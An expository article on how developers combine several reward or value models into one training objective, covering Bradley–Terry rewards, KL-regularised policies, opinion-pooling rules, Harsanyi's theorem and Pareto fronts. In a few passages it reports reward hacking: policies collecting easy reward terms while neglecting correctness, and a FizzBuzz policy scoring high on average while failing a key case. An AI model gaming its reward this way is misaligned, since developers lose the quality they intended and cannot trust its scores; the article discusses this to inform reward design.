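# Combining several reward or value models into one objective

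## What is being combined, and what each rule does

The developer of a language model seldom has just one measure of a good answer. It may have one model that scores helpfulness, another that estimates the chance of harm, and an automatic check of whether the code in an answer runs. The usual training methods train a model to increase a single number, so the developer has to combine the scores into one objective. It can add them, perhaps with weights, multiply them so that a low score anywhere pulls the product down, or give the worst score the most influence.

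Combining reward models is related to opinion pooling, the problem of merging several experts' probabilities for the same events, which statisticians have studied since at least the 1960s. Theorems about opinion pooling are relevant to reward models because, under the standard training objective, adding two rewards has the same effect as multiplying two language models' probabilities. One must therefore specify which quantity to average before choosing between an arithmetic and a geometric mean.

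### Where the scores come from

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a number. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which people (or another AI system) see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the picks to the numbers. If r(y) is the reward of answer y, the chance that a judge prefers y to another answer z is

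σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt therefore fits the data equally well, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of answers when the developer adds rewards, because it moves every answer's total equally, but it can change the ranking under the other rules. Suppose answer A has rewards of 1 and 3 from two models, and answer B has 2 and 2. B has the larger product (4 against 3) and the larger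 minimum (2 against 1). If we add 5 to both of the first model's rewards, which no comparison data could rule out, A has the larger product (18 against 14) and the larger minimum (3 against 2).

A value model scores an unfinished answer by predicting its final reward, averaged over the ways the answer might continue. An ordinary reward model is a poor substitute. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) cut pairs of answers in half and found that standard reward models identified the better one between 48% and 60% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding training terms that pulled each intermediate score toward the final one raised this to 88.9% for the largest model and left accuracy on finished answers about the same.

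A safety critic is a reward or value model that scores either the chance of harm or its severity. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the text so far. One can check this probability against how answers turn out. Safe RLHF, a training method that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, instead learns a cost model from judgments about which answers are more harmful, so its output is a position on a scale rather than a probability.

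In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained a small model on a safety score alone, with a reward of 1 for answers that a safety classifier passed and 0 for all others. The share of safe answers on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, according to a larger model acting as judge, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then tried a helpfulness score capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. Refusals fell to 5.3%, but the share of safe answers also fell, to 86.5% (98.1% according to a second judge). Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the developer's priorities, which have to be built into the combining rule.

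Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the usual approach to training on several rewards as adding them up and passing the total to the training algorithm.

### From a reward to a policy

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Understanding what adding rewards does requires knowing how training on a reward changes that distribution.

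Developers do not normally maximise reward without restraint. A learned reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues it too far ends in reward hacking: the measured reward rises while the intended quality falls. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before reward training. Write π₀ for the reference policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

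expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less freedom to increase reward.

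This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward over β, and Z rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e, about 2.7. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes Z but not the probabilities.

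The proof is short, and useful later. Call the solution π*. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy q, and, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, the objective collapses to

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy scores lower on the objective by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

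According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call the exponential form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived related results in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the form.

The formula can also be inverted. Any policy is optimal for the reward β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), as long as it gives some probability to every answer the reference can produce; otherwise the implied reward for some answers is minus infinity. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in its training method. One can therefore translate between combining rewards and combining policies.

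The formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much reward three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) gained for a given divergence from the reference policy, and all three fell well below the theoretical limit. Drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to that limit. The results below are therefore exact only for ideally trained policies and approximate for the ones developers have.

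### Averaging rewards multiplies policies

Suppose a developer trains two policies from the same reference policy with the same β: π₁ on reward r₁ and π₂ on reward r₂, each to its optimum. Choose weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one. Raise each policy to its weight and multiply:

π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ ∝ π₀^(w₁+w₂) × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β).

The exponent on π₀ is one, so the right-hand side is the reference policy times the exponential of the averaged reward divided by β. This is the optimal policy for the averaged reward. Averaging the rewards and training once therefore gives the same result as training a separate policy on each reward and taking the weighted geometric average of the two policies, rescaled to sum to one.

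Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a practical method in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They trained one model per objective and combined the models' probabilities while generating text, so a user could change the weights without retraining. Combining probabilities token by token only approximates the identity for whole answers. They also extended the result from KL divergence to a wider family of penalties.

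The weights w₁ and w₂ give the relative influence of the two rewards only if both policies were trained with the same β. If the policies had different penalties, β₁ and β₂, the combined exponent would be w₁r₁/β₁ + w₂r₂/β₂, so a policy trained with half the other's penalty would count double relative to its nominal weight.

Now compare a different way to use the same two policies. For each prompt, pick one policy at random, π₁ with probability w₁ and π₂ with probability w₂, and let it answer. The probability of an answer is then w₁π₁(y) + w₂π₂(y), the ordinary arithmetic average. People could fairly describe this as averaging the two models too, and it does something else entirely. By the backwards formula, the random mixture is the optimal policy for the reward

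β log( w₁ exp(r₁/β)/Z₁ + w₂ exp(r₂/β)/Z₂ ),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two policies' rescaling constants. For small β this is close to the larger of the two rewards, once each has been measured from the best score it can reach. An answer does well in the mixture if it scores well on either reward. Under the averaged reward it has to do reasonably on both, or extremely well on one.

Multiplying the rewards themselves, r₁ × r₂, matches neither average of the policies. As the example with answers A and B showed, it also needs a meaningful zero point, which Bradley–Terry data do not provide.

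### The three pools on one example

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes the three main rules for combining distributions p₁, …, pₙ into one. Each rule satisfies an axiom that the other two generally violate.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y).

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, is the weighted geometric average, with c as the rescaling constant:

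p(y) = c × p₁(y)^w₁ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ.

In both, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The multiplicative pool has no weights. It takes every distribution at full strength and multiplies by a fixed correcting distribution k:

p(y) = c × k(y) × p₁(y) × … × pₙ(y).

Machine-learning researchers call a model formed by multiplying distributions and rescaling a product of experts.

To see the pools differ, imagine that someone asks a language model which cleaning products react dangerously with one another. The model could give a full answer with chemistry and quantities, a careful answer that names the combinations to avoid, or a refusal. A policy trained for helpfulness gives these the probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A policy trained for safety gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. With equal weights, and a uniform correction for the multiplicative pool, the results are:

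| Answer | Helpfulness policy | Safety policy | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Careful | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.340 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The geometric pool uses the square root of each product, which is √(0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.084 for the full answer and 0.336 and 0.077 for the other two. Dividing each root by their sum, 0.497, gives the column in the table. The multiplicative pool rescales the products without taking square roots.

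The linear pool picks one of the two policies at random, with equal probability, and samples an answer from it. It therefore gives the full answer more than a third of the time, even though the safety policy assigns that answer a probability of only 0.01. The careful answer is not the most likely answer under either policy, but the geometric pool makes it about four times as likely as each alternative because it is the only answer to which both policies assign more than a very small probability.

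Averaging the rewards also produces the geometric pool. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, the helpfulness rewards are, up to a constant, the logarithms of 70, 29 and 1, or 4.25, 3.37 and 0. The safety rewards are 0, 3.66 and 4.09, so the averages are 2.12, 3.52 and 2.05. Exponentiating these averages and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities in the geometric column. Under the averaged reward with its KL penalty, the linear pool scores lower than the geometric pool by β times the divergence between them, which is about 0.24 here.

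The effect of the weights depends on the pooling rule. If the helpfulness policy gets 80% of the weight, the linear pool becomes 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. The geometric pool becomes 0.48, 0.49 and 0.04, so the careful answer is still narrowly the most likely and refusals almost vanish.

The example favors the geometric pool because it includes a decent compromise, the careful answer. If we remove that answer and rescale the two policies, both pools split about evenly between the full answer and the refusal. Multiplying policies can find a compromise only when one exists.

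If all the members of a multiplicative pool start from a shared distribution p, Dietrich and List show that the correcting distribution has to be proportional to 1/p^(n−1). Otherwise the product counts the shared starting point n times. For two policies that start from π₀, the corrected pool is proportional to π₁ × π₂ / π₀. Writing out the exponentials shows that this is proportional to π₀ × exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), the optimal policy when training on the sum of the rewards. Summing the rewards at full strength therefore gives the multiplicative pool with this correction, while averaging them gives the geometric pool.

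The uniform correction in the table applies only when the reference policy is uniform. If the reference policy instead assigns the three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the geometric pool of the same two policies stays the same, but the corrected multiplicative pool becomes 0.04, 0.79 and 0.17.

Summing n rewards with penalty β is the same as averaging them with penalty β/n, so choosing between a sum and an average amounts to choosing β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from errors in a reward grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. A developer who sums rewards of similar size and leaves β unchanged weakens the restraint on reward hacking with each term added, probably without meaning to.

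### What decides which rule fits

Pooling theory was developed for combining beliefs. If two models each estimate the probability that a program is correct, the program either is or isn't correct, and a good rule gets closer to the truth. Much the same applies to several reward models trained to predict the same human judgments, and to a safety critic that outputs a probability of harm. Helpfulness and safety, however, are not two estimates of one fact. The helpfulness policy's 0.70 results from a reward, a reference policy and a choice of β, and is not a 70% belief that the full answer is right. Halving β would change the number without adding any evidence. Dietrich and List similarly distinguish rules that track the truth from rules that represent every member fairly, and they think the linear pool can be defended only on grounds of fairness. Their arguments from evidence apply directly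 when the scores are beliefs, but if the scores express values, the axioms need a new justification, even though the mathematics still holds.

When the scores are beliefs, the right rule also depends on whether they rest on shared or separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9. If they all used the same data, the panel's answer should be 0.9, as the geometric pool gives. If each expert has private evidence that raised their estimate to 0.9 from a lower starting point, the panel knows more than any member does and should go higher. With two such experts who both started at 0.5, the multiplicative pool gives about 0.99. Reward models seldom have such separate evidence. Developers often fine-tune them from the same base model, so their errors tend to be correlated, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging more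 and more of them converges on their shared bias. Treating such models as independent counts the same evidence several times. When only some members share a piece of evidence, neither pool is right, and Dietrich and List point to more complicated methods.

With values, most of the dispute is about whether a high score on one objective may make up for a low score on another. A weighted sum allows this, and the weights set the rate of exchange. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, describes a summed reward in which correctness was one term of five. Points for looking like a good agent were often easier to earn than the point for being right, so a model could collect them and neglect correctness. The geometric pool of policies has the same problem because it is equivalent to a weighted sum. A low probability under one policy strongly discourages an answer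 without ruling it out, so an answer with a probability of 0.01 under the safety policy can still win if the helpfulness policy favors it strongly enough.

Developers who don't want a high score on one reward to make up for a low score on another have to build that restriction in. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, in which a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero, however helpful the answer. Liu and colleagues discuss counting an easy reward only after a harder one has passed a threshold. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm. Because that limit applies to an average, enough harmless answers can still offset a harmful one.

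Yamashita and colleagues show that a policy can earn a high average reward while almost always failing one of the checks being averaged. They trained a small policy to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and checked each program on every input from 1 to 60. When the reward was the fraction of checks passed, the policy reached an average of 98.07% partway through training, but its probability of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%. Up to 60, 33 is the only multiple of both 3 and 11, so getting it wrong lowered the reward by only 1/60.

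## The case for adding: weighted sums and averages

The FizzBuzz policy shows how badly an average can mislead, but weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine objectives in problems that require a series of decisions, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). This is partly because they are convenient, but two theorems also support adding. One derives the weighted sum of values from a few principles of rational choice, and the other derives the weighted average of probabilities from two requirements on pooling. Adding rewards corresponds to multiplying policies rather than averaging them, so the theorems support different ways of combining the same two models.

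### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about how a group should rank its options when its members rank them differently. The members were people, but they can equally be objectives such as helpfulness and safety. The theorem has four premises:

- Each member ranks gambles by expected utility. That is, one can give every outcome a number so that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
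- The group ranks gambles by expected utility too.
- The members and the group use the same probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states this result for the value functions of AI agents and notes that the same weights must apply in every situation.

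*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum with almost no mathematics, using an example in which two people receive fruit. The same steps also work for an answer with a helpfulness utility h and a safety utility s, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined utility is V(h, s), with V(0, 0) set to 0.

Compare two gambles. The first gives an answer with utilities (h, s) half the time and the worst answer, (0, 0), the other half. The second gives (h, 0) half the time and (0, s) the other half. Expected helpfulness is h/2 in both and expected safety is s/2 in both, so the group must be indifferent. Equating the two expected utilities gives

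V(h, s) = V(h, 0) + V(0, s).

Now compare a certain (h, 0) with a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability h and (0, 0) otherwise. Expected helpfulness is h either way and safety is 0 either way, so V(h, 0) = h × V(1, 0). The same argument gives V(0, s) = s × V(0, 1). Calling V(1, 0) and V(0, 1) the weights, we have

V(h, s) = w₁h + w₂s.

This derivation assumes that every combination of scores is possible, including an answer that is perfectly helpful but maximally unsafe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without this assumption, but the weights may not be unique.

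Multiplying these utilities violates one premise or another. Take a coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average product is 1/2 for the first and 0 for the second, even though each objective's expected utility is 1/2 in both. Averaging each objective first and then multiplying gives both flips 1/4. But then the second flip is worth more than either of its outcomes, which no ranking by expected utility allows.

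Not everyone thinks that last pattern is irrational. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for a benefit can be better than giving it to one person outright, because the coin gives both people a fair chance. Many people find this argument convincing when the scores represent people. It is much weaker when they represent helpfulness and safety, which have no claim to a fair chance, but it becomes relevant again if they represent different groups of users.

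A developer who gives safety strict priority, never trading any of it for any amount of helpfulness, also has to reject the premise of expected utility, which implies that a small enough risk of a bad outcome can be worth taking for a sufficiently likely improvement. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning and shows that no single reward can express a strict priority between objectives except in degenerate cases, such as when the rewards are equivalent or exact opposites.

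### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi proved that weights exist, but didn't show what they are. His 1955 premise permits negative ones. To get positive weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger premise, that a gamble is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts, Harsanyi also argued for equal weights between people, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would be should give each the same probability. Helpfulness and safety aren't people whom someone could turn out to be, so this argument gives no exchange rate between them.

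The developer also has to choose the units, because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying the safety scores by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore means little until the developer has fixed the units, which is one reason to normalise rewards before adding them.

A harder problem is that a reward may not be a utility. The theorem covers scores whose expected value measures how good a gamble is. A Bradley–Terry reward comes from choices between definite answers, not gambles, so the right utility could be a curved function of the reward. Amartya Sen raised this objection against Harsanyi's use of the theorem to defend utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone isn't enough. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total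 utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have 3.16. Adding utilities then favors equality, although both pairs have the same total well-being.

Pitis discusses related theorems that permit a sum of transformed scores, m(V₁) + m(V₂), for some increasing function m. Under Harsanyi's premises, m must also be linear if the scores are already expected utilities. If they aren't, m might be the logarithm, and a sum of logarithms ranks definite answers the same way a product does. So Harsanyi's theorem does not determine whether a developer should add or multiply raw reward scores.

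The scores also have to be accurate. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes that the guarantee of an efficient outcome holds for correctly specified utilities, which learned rewards rarely are. A single reward model may also already combine people's preferences by a rule other than adding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that when developers fit one model to comparisons from people who disagree, the result matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for the options ranked below it. This rule ignores how strongly someone prefers an option.

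The premise of shared probabilities matters because two people may both welcome a bet when each expects to win, which is hardly a reason for the pair to want it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) recovers Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as the special case in which the parties share beliefs, and Mongin's impossibility theorem formalizes the conflict between differing beliefs and unanimity. Pitis suggests evaluating every objective with one set of probabilities, such as those of the agent combining them. This is a constraint for value models because two models trained on different policies' continuations make different predictions, so their sum doesn't have Harsanyi's guarantee.

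Adding objectives that discount the future at different rates can produce an agent that doesn't follow its own plans, even when beliefs agree. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and work, worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. When the two values are added, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, but tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. Pitis proves that if the objectives' discount rates may differ, no combined preference can both satisfy Harsanyi's premises and stay consistent over time, unless the reward depends on what the agent has already done. A reward that arrives once, for a finished answer, avoids the problem.

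### Can weighted sums reach every good policy?

Machine-learning researchers often reject weighted sums because of the shape of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss any part of the front that curves inward, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats the point.

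Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. No answer beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights that sum to one, C always totals 0.4, while the better of A and B always totals at least 0.5, so no weights select C.

This is correct if the model must always give the same answer. But a language model samples its answers, and a policy that gives A and B equal probability has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5). Both are better than C's scores, so C isn't on the front once randomisation is allowed.

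Choosing at random between two policies gives expected scores on the straight line between theirs, so the set of achievable expected scores is convex. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a line (or a plane, with more objectives) that leaves the whole set on one side. The direction of that line supplies the weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that with randomised policies, maximising weighted sums with strictly positive weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy and no others. A weight of zero can allow a worse policy to tie with a better one. For example, if two policies both score 0.8 on the first objective but 0.2 and 0.7 on the second, they tie when all the weight is on the first.

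*Panacea* (2024) proves the same coverage for reinforcement learning from human feedback and two other ways of training language models, assuming that the model can represent any distribution over answers. For long-running decision problems with K objectives, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a randomised mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough. This holds even when the combining rule is not a weighted sum, as long as improving one objective always improves the combined objective.

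Real networks can't represent every distribution, and training may not find the best one they can represent. Lu and colleagues also make this argument, saying that the map from a network's parameters to its scores is far from convex. They propose adjusting the rewards during training. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They multiplied the weighted sum by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor was larger when the latest version of the model extended the front found so far. With GRPO and weights that favored accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

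That factor scales all three rewards together without changing their proportions, so any gains cannot have come from reaching points that fixed proportions miss. These results are therefore better evidence about how training proceeds than about the geometry of weighted sums. Lu and colleagues' second method does change the proportions.

A more practical weakness is that adjusting the weights can be a poor way to control the compromise between objectives. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two options, scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, both options and every mixture of them total 0.5, so the weighted sum gives no reason to choose any particular compromise. If the weights change slightly, one option scores higher than the other and every mixture.

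The KL penalty removes the tie because it makes the best policy unique, but it doesn't necessarily remove the jump. If the reference policy gives both options equal probability, raising the first objective's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the second option's probability from 49.7% to 50.3% when β is 1. When β is 0.01, it moves from 23% to 77%, and when β is 0.001, from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that, because of this concentration, a model trained with a weak penalty on one set of weights does worse than it could have for anyone who wants different weights.

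The convexity argument also applies only to expected scores. A coin flip between A and B beats C on average, but each user gets either an unsafe answer or an unhelpful one. A developer can rationally prefer to give everyone C, but must then deny that the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. Taking the square root of each score before adding gives C a total of 1.26, compared with 1 for A or B, so a weighted sum can select C once the units reflect what the developer wants.

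### Averaging probabilities

For probabilities, the case for the arithmetic average rests on a theorem that Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981. If there are more than two possible worlds (complete, mutually exclusive ways things could turn out), linear pools, which are weighted arithmetic averages, are the only rules that satisfy two axioms. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to return the members' distribution whenever they all have the same one.

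The reason is that when two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities, both for each member and for the pool. Let D be the function that turns the members' probabilities for an event into the pooled probability. One can show that D must be the same for every event. So D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y list the members' probabilities for the two events. The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one.

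This argument does not apply when there are only two possible worlds, and the geometric pool then satisfies both axioms too. A developer combining several safety critics, each giving a single probability that an answer is harmful, can therefore use either the linear or the geometric pool without violating the axioms.

The theorem also rules out giving a model more weight on the events it predicts best. Suppose one model assigns three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Using the first model's probability for the first outcome and the second model's for the other two gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1.6. Rescaling would make them sum to 1, but each pooled probability would then depend on the others.

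Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, extend the theorem to cases that don't require a probability for every combination of events, and show that the linear pool is still the only option in a large class of them. They also compare it with combining yes-or-no judgments or rankings, where the corresponding axioms lead to dictatorship, meaning one member decides everything. Models that output probabilities leave more room for compromise than models that output only verdicts.

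### Relabelling and the paraphrase example

McConway showed that eventwise independence is equivalent to the marginalisation property, under which merging several outcomes into one gives the same result whether it is done before or after pooling. This means nobody can manipulate the pooled probability of an outcome by splitting it into finer ones.

Language models need this kind of protection because they can express the same content in many ways. Suppose two models both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, but one nearly always uses one wording for it and the other nearly always uses another:

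| | "Yes", first wording | "Yes", second wording | "Yes" in total | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric pool | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

In the geometric pool, each wording of "yes" gets √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07 before rescaling, and "no" gets 0.50. Dividing by the total, 0.64, gives the two wordings of "yes" a combined probability of about 0.22. The models agree completely on the content, but their difference in style cuts the probability of "yes" by more than half. If the wordings are merged first, the geometric pool gives "yes" 0.50.

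Averaging rewards has the same problem because it produces the geometric pool of the trained policies. If these two models are the optimal policies for two rewards, training on the average reward yields a policy that answers "yes" 22% of the time. A developer can't use both Harsanyi's theorem and the theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway to justify the same combination. The first supports adding the rewards, while the second supports averaging the probabilities, which here means picking one of the two models at random.

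Which argument applies depends on what the models are meant to measure. If they are estimating whether the answer is "yes", the drop to 0.22 is an error. If the two rewards measure real objections to each wording, for example because one is rude and the other is misleading, then moving probability away from both is what the developer asked for.

### Is the average a good belief?

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists an argument from accuracy among the reasons to prefer linear pooling. The Brier score, which measures error as the squared distance between the probabilities and the actual outcome, illustrates the argument. Under Model 1's probabilities, a forecast's expected error exceeds Model 1's own by the squared distance between the two. In the paraphrase example, this excess is 0.115 for the linear pool and 0.234 for the geometric pool. The figures are the same under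 Model 2's probabilities, so the linear pool has the lower expected error under both. In general, for any pooled distribution that isn't a weighted average of the models' distributions, some weighted average has lower expected error under every model's probabilities.

That shows the average is acceptable to the members, but it doesn't show that the average makes good use of what they know. Dietrich and List raise this objection when they doubt that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, ignoring what each thinks about snow and wind separately. Linear pools also lack external Bayesianity, which is the main argument for the geometric pool.

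Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, regard marginalisation itself as a defect because it discards information about who is reliable. They imagine asking two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. One gives New Jersey 0.85 and is certain that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that he is an extraterrestrial. Someone who saw only the answers about residence might weight the professors equally. The full answers suggest ignoring the second, although Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that people who believe in resident extraterrestrials might be good at tracking celebrities. A linear pool with fixed weights can't adjust to the answers about extraterrestrials, but the developer could use them to choose the weights beforehand.

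Averaging has a stronger epistemic justification than these objections suggest. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) argues that researchers dismissed the linear pool too hastily, and considers sources that learned their probabilities from data. Suppose one model learned from 300 answers of some kind, 30 of them harmful, and another learned from 100 different answers of the same kind, also with 30 harmful. Their estimates of the harmful share are 10% and 30%. The combined data has 60 harmful answers out of 400, or 15%, which is the linear average with weights of three quarters and one quarter. Separate estimates of how often such answers are harmful should therefore be averaged, weighted by sample size. Multiplication makes more sense for independent clues about whether one particular answer is harmful, since those should reinforce each other.

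Averaging works less well when the models agree about how events are related. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, with independent tosses. Averaging the distributions for the two extremes gives two heads a probability of 0.13. But the average chance of heads on one toss is 0.3, so if the tosses were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.09. The difference comes from a correlation that averaging introduced and neither original distribution contained. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct a pair of bets that look fair at the averaged odds but have an expected loss of up to $10, which is largest when the true chance of heads is 0.3.

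The expected loss is zero if the true chance is exactly 0.1 or 0.5. The linear pool is the right belief for someone who thinks that one of the two models is correct but has no idea which, because seeing one head then makes another more likely, but it is wrong for someone who thinks that the truth lies between them. The equal-weight geometric pool of the same two distributions keeps the tosses independent, with a 0.25 chance of heads. However, Dietrich and List report that no linear, geometric or multiplicative pool preserves every kind of independence unless one member dictates the result, and they question whether a pool should preserve accidental independence.

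## The case for multiplying: geometric pools and products of experts

The main argument for multiplying probabilities is that a geometric pool gives the same result whether a developer updates each model on new evidence and then pools them, or pools first and then updates the pooled distribution. With a linear pool, the two orders generally give different results.

### Updating before or after pooling

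A likelihood function L gives the probability L(y) of seeing a piece of evidence if y is true. Bayes' rule updates a distribution p by multiplying each p(y) by L(y) and rescaling. A pooling rule has external Bayesianity if updating every member's distribution on the same L and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating on L. Madansky introduced this requirement in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. The idea was that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

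Geometric pools satisfy the requirement because their weights sum to one. After the update, member i's distribution is proportional to pᵢL, so the pool of the updated distributions is proportional to

(p₁L)^w₁ × … × (pₙL)^wₙ = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ × L.

This is the original pool updated on L. Each member has its own rescaling constant, but in a product the constants affect every y equally, so the final rescaling removes them. In a linear pool each constant multiplies only its own member's term, so they don't cancel.

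Take the cleaning-products example again, and suppose that new evidence cuts the likelihood of the full answer to a tenth, so that L is 0.1 for the full answer and 1 for the other two. The helpfulness policy moves from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to 0.19, 0.78 and 0.03. The safety policy hardly moves, because it almost never gave the full answer anyway. With equal weights, and a uniform correction for the multiplicative pool, the results are:

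| Rule and order | Full | Careful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, update first | 0.095 | 0.589 | 0.316 |
| Linear, pool first | 0.052 | 0.500 | 0.448 |
| Geometric, either order | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Multiplicative, update first | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.050 |
| Multiplicative, pool first | 0.006 | 0.944 | 0.050 |

For a policy, cutting an answer's probability to a tenth before rescaling is the same as subtracting β × log 10, about 2.3β, from its reward. So for rewards, external Bayesianity means that the developer gets the same result by subtracting a penalty from every reward before averaging them or by subtracting it once from the average.

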